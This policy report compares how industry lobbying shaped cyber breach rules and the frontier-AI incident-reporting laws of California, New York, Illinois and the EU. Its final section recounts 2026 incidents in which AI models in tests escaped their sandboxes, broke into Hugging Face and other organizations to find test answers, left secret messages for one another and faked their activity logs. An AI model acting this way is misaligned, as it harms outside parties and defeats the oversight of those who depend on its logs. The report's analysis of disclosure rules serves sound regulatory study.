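This explanation fits most of the cases. The bank regulators wanted early warning of serious trouble, so they excluded speculative incidents but kept the 36-hour deadline. The SEC wanted investors to hear about material attacks promptly, so it dropped technical detail but kept the four-day deadline. The explanation also accounts for why the SEC accepted the argument that early disclosure could cause harm as a reason to shorten reports, but not to delay them.

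The explanation becomes circular if we infer an agency's purpose from the requests it accepted, because every accepted request will then seem to serve that purpose. We should instead rely on the purpose the agency stated in its proposal, before it read the comments.

Two decisions fit that standard badly. The SEC said in its proposal that it wanted to standardize disclosures as well as speed them up, but it ended up letting each company decide whether a theft of data was important enough to mention. That may have been a reasonable compromise, but it didn't make disclosures more uniform. HHS accepted the harm test for medical records in 2009 and abandoned it in 2013, although the statute's purpose hadn't changed. By 2013, HHS had seen that some organizations interpreted the test more generously than it had intended, and senior House members had objected from the start.

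CISA's final rule is another test of whether agencies mainly accept industry arguments that serve the agencies' stated purpose. The 2024 proposal was meant to help the government detect patterns across industries, which requires wide coverage but not necessarily a long questionnaire. If they do, CISA should be more willing to shorten the questionnaire than to exempt whole industries from reporting. A deep cut in coverage would be evidence against this explanation, unless the new administration had changed the rule's purpose.

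### Does a united coalition do better?

Disunity hurt industry in Congress, where banks and retailers supported rival breach bills and neither bill became law. But unity has not been enough to win. Several leading business associations and both major stock exchanges wanted the SEC to let companies delay disclosure until they had contained an incident, and the SEC refused. The financial associations' joint petition to repeal Item 1.05 has also not succeeded so far.

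A large coalition isn't always necessary either. Only two commenters made the duplication argument that the bank regulators accepted for clearing and payment systems supervised by the SEC. The SEC requires reports to cover only the "material aspects" of an incident, a limit that resembles a request it attributes to one commenter. Both requests were narrow and easy to carry out, and officials could understand them without many comment letters.

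Dwidar's finding about diverse coalitions fits the SEC case better than the number of allies does. The SEC accepted companies' requests for the national security delay and for dropping the disclosure of directors' cybersecurity expertise, both of which had outside support. Companies and their supporters were not in formal coalitions, but their agreement probably reassured the SEC that it was not simply doing companies a favor.

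Haeder and Yackee found only mixed evidence that unity helps lobbyists change rules. Contrary to their expectation, rules did not change significantly more when only one type of group, or only groups with the same political leaning, lobbied the White House. They found an effect only when they counted one-sided meetings separately for each kind of group. Rules changed more with each meeting attended only by industry, and there was weaker evidence of the same for meetings attended only by Democratic-leaning groups or only by Republican-leaning ones. These counts also rise with the amount of lobbying, so the results may reflect persistence or the absence of opponents rather than unity.

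### Does a recent incident weaken industry's influence?

Major incidents help explain why governments create disclosure rules. California's law followed the payroll breach, other states' laws followed the ChoicePoint disclosure, and CIRCIA followed SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Each incident weakened the position of companies that had opposed a new duty or would have opposed one.

The explanation fits the contents of the rules much less well. California narrowed its trigger within months of the payroll breach. The bank regulators proposed their rule a month after the government learned of the SolarWinds campaign, and narrowed it six months after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The bank groups asked for CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline in the summer after the shutdown. Public alarm seems to have made it harder to prevent a rule but not much harder to change its terms. Legislators in a hurry to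 pass something may even have been more willing to bargain with companies.

*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments, and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. The health rule fits this finding, since House members had pressed HHS to drop a test that many industry commenters wanted.

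But members of Congress can also side with industry. House Republicans asked the SEC to withdraw its rule in 2025, and the financial associations petitioned for repeal two months later. If Hall and Miler are right about how lobbyists help legislators, congressional attention is sometimes a result of lobbying rather than a check on it.

Of the three explanations, the agency's own purpose accounts for the most decisions, and support from groups outside industry comes second. Recent incidents mainly explain why a rule was being considered at all. This ranking is based on only a handful of rules, and the cases are not independent because many of the same associations lobbied on several of them. Another researcher could reasonably weigh the cases differently.

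### Expert correction or weaker oversight?

A company that gets a rule changed may be helping the agency or escaping scrutiny. In the more favorable view, officials ask for comments because they don't run banks or hospitals and will write some provisions that can't work. In the less favorable view, companies have the most to gain from weak rules and the most money to spend arguing for them. Haeder and Yackee don't choose between these views. They point out that anyone can lobby the White House about a rule, but doing it well may take knowledge and resources that many groups lack.

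To judge which view is right, we can ask whether people with different interests supported the change, what information it removed, and whether industry's predictions came true. We can't judge this from the amount of text that industry changed.

The SEC's decision not to make companies add up unrelated minor incidents looks mostly like expert correction. Companies explained why the task was impractical, a supporter of the idea also worried about excessive reporting, and the SEC still covered related attacks that are material together. The national security delay also looks like correction, because investors' representatives wanted some kind of delay too.

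The security argument for removing the specific question about stolen data was weak. The thieves already know what they took, and a company could say it lost customer records without explaining how someone might steal more. Companies must still mention a theft they judge material, but investors now depend more on that judgment.

The health rule comes closest to an experiment, because HHS tried industry's preferred harm test for four years before replacing it with a stricter one. Industry was right that some incidents don't need a notice, but its test let organizations withhold too many notices. HHS could distinguish the sound argument from the flawed test only because it later checked how organizations were using the rule.

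Nobody has published a similar check of the 36-hour rule. Narrowing the definition may have spared regulators hundreds of useless calls or hidden near misses that other banks could have learned from. Regulators could find out by asking a random sample of banks for the incidents they decided not to report last year and working out how many would have justified a warning to someone else.

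## What must AI developers report, and who shaped those duties?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents. All three use the same definition of an incident. California legislators narrowed that definition in 2025 much as the bank regulators had narrowed theirs, mainly by requiring actual harm. The European Union's reporting duty is wider and sets shorter deadlines for some of the worst cases. Many technology companies now want Congress to replace the state laws with a federal standard.

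### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but all frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

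- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

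A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight. The law is unclear on whether actual harm must reach those figures before a developer has to report it.

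Suppose a spy copies the weights of an unreleased model. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The developer must report the theft under the first category only if it leads to someone being hurt, and by then the developer may be unable to connect the two. Deception is the only category that can cover near misses, because the others apply only after harm has occurred.

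A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or name the safeguard that failed, details that have been disappearing from state breach notices. It may amend the report if it learns more but, unlike a public company under Item 1.05, doesn't have to.

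The public can't obtain the reports through California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming developers. The summaries may be vague, because so few companies train models of this size that a detailed description could identify the developer.

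Members of the public can report incidents to the office too, although it doesn't have to review their reports. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those summaries might reveal some of the near misses that the incident definition leaves out.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

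### When a federal standard can replace state reporting

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and doing so will count as complying with California's reporting rules. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law. The declaration could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on that developer.

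This test resembles CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports, except that California doesn't require the federal agency to share the reports it receives. A developer could report an incident to the federal agency without the state learning of it, and the annual summaries would be incomplete.

New York closed this gap when it copied the provision. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer using a federal standard to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. The developer writes only one report and both governments receive it, which was the aim of the better harmonization proposals in cybersecurity. Neither state's provision has had much use so far, because Congress has not passed a general reporting duty for frontier developers.

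In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. The July version of SB 53 had no provision for recognizing federal standards, but the September version did. OpenAI's letter may have contributed to the change. The provision was narrower than OpenAI's request, however, because it recognized only federal standards at least as strict as California's, and only for incident reports.

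### How the definition became narrower

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a much stronger law the year before. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, hire independent auditors and withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have given them 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft of weights or a critical failure of safety controls. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it focused on the largest models and ignored how people used them.

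Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that developers be required to report incidents and that users be allowed to. They noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses as well as injuries. Wiener added reporting duties to SB 53 the next month. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), includes the bill's text and amendments that Wiener had accepted. The table compares that version with the enacted law.

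| Trigger | July 2025, with amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, change or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from such a risk | Harm from such a risk, more narrowly defined |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
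| Dangerous capability | First time a model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | No duty |

The July version would have covered the spy who copied the weights. It would also have required developers to tell the state when a model first became capable of dangerous tasks, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The enacted law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, so the public might still learn of such a capability, but possibly months after it first appeared.

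The July amendments also created the 24-hour tier and the annual summaries. The committee had asked whether the attorney general, who was then due to receive the reports, could respond quickly enough to an imminent threat. The 15-day deadline, five times as long as SB 1047's, was already in the bill, so Wiener had decided to relax the deadline before the committee collected these letters.

In a second analysis that September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the ways the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These include limiting some incident categories to actual harm, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping independent audits. The analysis doesn't link each change to a particular opponent.

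The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition that included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In a July letter, the coalition complained that the bill defined a catastrophic risk as coming from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law mentions only a single incident. The coalition also objected to covering models that merely "assist" in a cyberattack, or commit crimes with "limited human intervention". The enacted law covers only cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight. It might therefore not cover a devastating attack on hospitals that a criminal used a model to plan and run, if the criminal supervised the model throughout.

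The coalition also gave six examples of what the definition could exclude. The legislature added exclusions that match three of them: publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. It did not exclude blackmail, theft by deception or cyber threats, the other three examples. This looks more like bargaining over a list than the legislature giving way in general, and it is strong evidence that the coalition influenced the definition.

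The coalition had less success with the reporting procedure. It argued in July and September that developers might not know all the facts within 15 days and should have more flexibility, but the deadline stayed. The argument was weak because the report can be a few sentences long and the developer can amend it. The coalition also wanted developers to have 60 days to correct any violation before facing a fine. The July amendments would have given them 30 days for minor first violations, but the enacted law has no such grace period.

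Its complaint about downstream developers was more reasonable. A company that publishes a model's weights may know nothing about what other people do with modified copies. The law partly addresses this by starting the clock only when the developer discovers an incident. But a developer that doesn't monitor how people use its models will discover fewer incidents. The mutual fund industry identified the same weakness in California's breach bill in 2002.

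The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed the bill outright. It called catastrophic risk a vague term for hypothetical scenarios and said that evasion of human control, which was part of the definition, was too abstract without technical criteria. The legislature kept that part. The association also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which wasn't in the July text.

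Some developers supported regulation. In July the committee justified adding a $100 million revenue threshold partly by noting that Anthropic's recent proposal for transparency rules mentioned that figure. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, writing that it "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. It argued that companies might otherwise weaken their safety disclosures to compete. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

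The bill's sponsors included the Secure AI Project and Encode, which campaign on AI safety. In July the Secure AI Project praised the "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents" and stressed that the bill would add little to what companies already did. That helped present the bill as moderate, but may have made it harder to oppose an even narrower definition. The sponsors kept mandatory reporting, public submissions and protection for whistleblowers, which the industry coalition had also tried to limit.

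Some of the earlier wording survives in the chapter on whistleblowers, which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, the misuse or theft of weights counts if it causes property damage, even if nobody is injured. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't extend the company's duty to report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version legislators passed in 2025 would have covered unauthorized access to model weights, critical failures of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event suggested the model could cause critical harm. Developers would have had to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours,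 according to the copy on CounselStack. That version also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. The following month its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, introduced the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the act's text with language much closer to SB 53 and adopted California's four incident categories. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which had been one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Like the 36-hour rule for banks, the final version narrowed the definition but kept the short deadline.

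Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
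| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Reporting applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Apparently January 2027 |

The Illinois date is uncertain because the law takes effect in stages. Wilson Sonsini reports that most provisions apply from January 1, 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many substantive duties, including those on safety frameworks, begin in 2028.

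New York's reporting deadline is ambiguous. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The developer could wait for the later deadline if these are alternatives, but must meet the earlier one if each creates a duty. Illinois avoids the problem by basing its deadline only on reasonable belief, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

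These differences will add little work for developers. Companies operating in all three states will follow the shortest deadline, as they followed strict states' rules on breach notices, so California's 15 days will matter less after January. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois also asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. A developer could send almost the same page to all three states. By copying one another, the states have harmonized their rules more than federal agencies have in cybersecurity, although they also copied the gaps in the definition.

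New York has more power over developers than California does. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The new office can also write regulations. It opened registration on November 10, 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

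Illinois instead relies on independent audits, which California dropped. An auditor with access to a company's records might find an incident that the company failed to report. New York may soon add audits too, under a proposal described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

California's choices could still influence later laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, notes that officials have not yet settled questions such as how to triage incident reports. Several of its contributors have since taken jobs with organizations that administer the rule or must follow it, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

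### The European Union's wider duty

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act's definition of a serious incident has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads to one person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act itself gives developers of general-purpose models no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the Commission published in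 July 2025, supplies one for each kind of incident:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, the developer also reports the chain of events, the root cause and its response. It would have five days to report a spy who copied its model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt.

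The two systems suit different purposes. European officials should learn about more incidents and their causes than Californian officials, who will receive fewer reports, nearly all about disasters. The short American form makes sense as an emergency alert, but its 15-day deadline is too long for that purpose. The main alert in an emergency is the 24-hour notice to the police.

The reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and developers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act let the Commission enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, which is optional, while Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. A developer that doesn't sign must still report, but it can argue about what "undue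 delay" means.

### The campaign for one federal standard

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, as part of a large budget bill. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium, and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

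President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, after an attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill failed. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with laws they found onerous. The order couldn't repeal state laws, so it mainly gave states a reason to fear lawsuits and lost grants. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

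The campaign also moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors a national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Meta funded its own committees to influence state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The developers have therefore been divided, unlike the financial associations over Item 1.05.

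In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected almost at once, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

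Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Congress had enacted neither draft by early December 2026, and both face some of the same obstacles as the national breach bills.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

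Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't build a different one for each state. They say conflicting requirements would raise costs, especially for smaller companies, and that a single large state could set national policy. They also say that stolen models and AI-assisted weapons are national security matters that federal agencies are better equipped to handle.

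State officials reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Pritzker said when signing SB 315 that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," but that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of rules, according to Capitol News Illinois. California's law already gives way to federal law where Congress preempts it. It also overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the state has accepted the case for uniformity within California.

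The argument that state laws conflict is currently weak for incident reporting. The three states share a definition and much of a form, and their federal-standard provisions could reduce duplicate reports without preemption. The argument would be stronger if New York or another state adopted a wider definition on its own. The national security argument is better, because a state emergency office may not know how to respond when a foreign government steals a model. But that is a reason to send reports to a federal agency as well as the state, which the states already allow.

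If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal law that required developers to report more incidents, the government could learn of thefts of model weights and other near misses that state reports now leave out. But if Congress suspended the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, developers could decide for themselves whether to tell any American government about an incident.

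## What did the AI incidents of 2026 reveal about the reporting rules?

California's reporting law for AI developers, SB 53, had its first serious test in July 2026, six months after it took effect. OpenAI models undergoing internal testing gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. State officials said OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the two companies and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access.

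### Who disclosed what

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The intrusion ran from July 9 to July 13, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

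| Date, 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 28 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A 23-page account from Hugging Face; a short update from OpenAI |
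| July 30 | Anthropic | Its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests |
| By August 10 | Meta | Its AI had gained unauthorized access to an outside company's systems |
| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Agents using an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions during its tests |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups | Longer reports on the Hugging Face incident |

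Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face incident. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators that the company reviewed about 141,000 test logs after reading about the incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so Anthropic's models did not have to break out of it. They got into real organizations whose names resembled those in the exercise.

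A confidential report from OpenAI to the state might never have prompted that search, and the state's annual summaries don't start until 2027.

However, companies did not disclose everything. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in early September to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Other developers' silence is therefore weak evidence that they have had no incidents.

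### Did the Hugging Face incident meet the legal definition?

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena compared the incident with the four categories of critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

The category for unauthorized access to a model's weights doesn't apply, because it covers only access that results in death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured.

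The category for catastrophic risk fits the conduct better, because it covers this kind of cyberattack, carried out with no meaningful human oversight by models that had evaded their developer's control. But the harm has to come from a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and it is hard to argue that a risk of that size materialized.

The incident is most naturally described as a loss of control, but that category also requires death or bodily injury. At the August hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, would not say whether the incident was legally a loss of control while the company was still investigating. His answer wouldn't have affected the duty to report, because nobody was hurt.

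That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. It has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the behavior of AI systems. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This condition now looks much easier to meet, unless the agents did this for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's monitoring.

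The deception must also have occurred outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not to see whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business.

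Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the incident was far from mass injury or destruction. They also noted that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. But the condition concerns what an incident shows about future risk, so an incident can meet it without causing much damage. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed models could do in real systems what had until then been theoretical. A regulator could cite that statement to argue that OpenAI should have reported.

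The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger by September than when Arnold and Llerena wrote, though still far from certain. The evidence of faked logs became public five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, and this delay illustrates their main objection to the definition. A developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and what the incident implies about catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report, but a report should help answer those questions. A 15-day deadline does little good if nobody can tell in that time whether it applies.

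### What California's officials said

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. He acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent incidents from voluntary disclosures. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the office's new reporting portal had received anything. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had filed a report.

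Snow also didn't say which of the four categories the office had considered. When Bauer-Kahan listed the law's thresholds, she mentioned death, injury and $1 billion in damage, but not deception. The hearing's background paper also left out deception. The office may have analyzed that category privately, but Snow testified sixteen days before the evidence of faked logs came out. Neither he nor the office's later statement to Mission Local indicated that the office had looked at the question again.

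In that statement, a spokesperson said the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This is sensible. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, for example, existing breach laws already apply, and a report to an AI safety office would add little.

But it is a poor reason to leave out the Hugging Face incident, because the AI models were the intruders. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developer did not want) to solve a hard task. Legislators could require reports of break-ins by a developer's own models without requiring a report of every attack on a developer.

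One of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model, and Guru suggested that legislators consider whether the law's computing threshold was still right. A wider list of reportable incidents would not have covered that model unless the threshold also changed.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the stronger bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident because the bill had several triggers. The bill's text mostly supports him. Reportable incidents included a critical failure of the developer's controls and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident arguably fits both categories, and neither requires deception or injury.

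Wiener is probably right, but SB 1047 would not have made the duty to report automatic. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which the bill defined largely in terms of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Arnold and Llerena think a very similar condition is the hardest to meet in SB 53.

### What voluntary disclosure revealed

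| | Report required by SB 53 | Voluntary disclosures about Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | State officials, who may share it with other governments | Anyone |
| Description | A short, plain statement | The models involved, the missing safeguards, the course of the intrusion and the other accounts the models used |
| Earlier warning signs | Not required | Several in the preceding weeks |
| Later findings | Optional amendment | Repeated updates and a technical report |
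| Outside review | Not required | Two research groups, within limits they agreed with OpenAI |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million for a large developer | None |

Voluntary disclosure produced far more information than SB 53 would have required. Bauer-Kahan made this point at the hearing, before the most detailed reports appeared. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to Mission Local, the outside review found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

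Those warning signs were near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. Reporting them might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had the information and the state might not have known what to do with it. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write up what had happened for a regulator, and might have taken it more seriously as a result.

OpenAI also faced unusual pressure to explain itself. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Three days after that, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it. A developer whose models broke into a less observant company might face no such pressure, although Anthropic did come forward about cases it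 had found in its own logs.

OpenAI's cooperation had limits too. The outside researchers could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were or how well it had responded. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode as saying the report was good but did not really cover OpenAI's organizational failures. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked for the logs but did not get them, according to a letter from his office.

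Arnold and Llerena note that voluntary reporting also draws the most scrutiny to the companies that disclose the most. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. A developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report afterward, much as European banks do under DORA. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident.

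### How the companies' positions changed

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing as well as after release. These incidents would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

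This wording would cover the Hugging Face incident but not ordinary attacks on AI companies. It might not cover the model that escaped and posted to GitHub, if it never threatened anyone else's security. The state would also learn nothing from a duty to monitor unless the developer had to report what it found.

OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, when an amendment had little chance of passing. It therefore risked little that week, but it also gave its opponents a position they could quote back to it the following year.

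Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted rules that its smaller competitors could not afford. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company specializing in AI control systems, said the changes could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, but added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb the cost of compliance.

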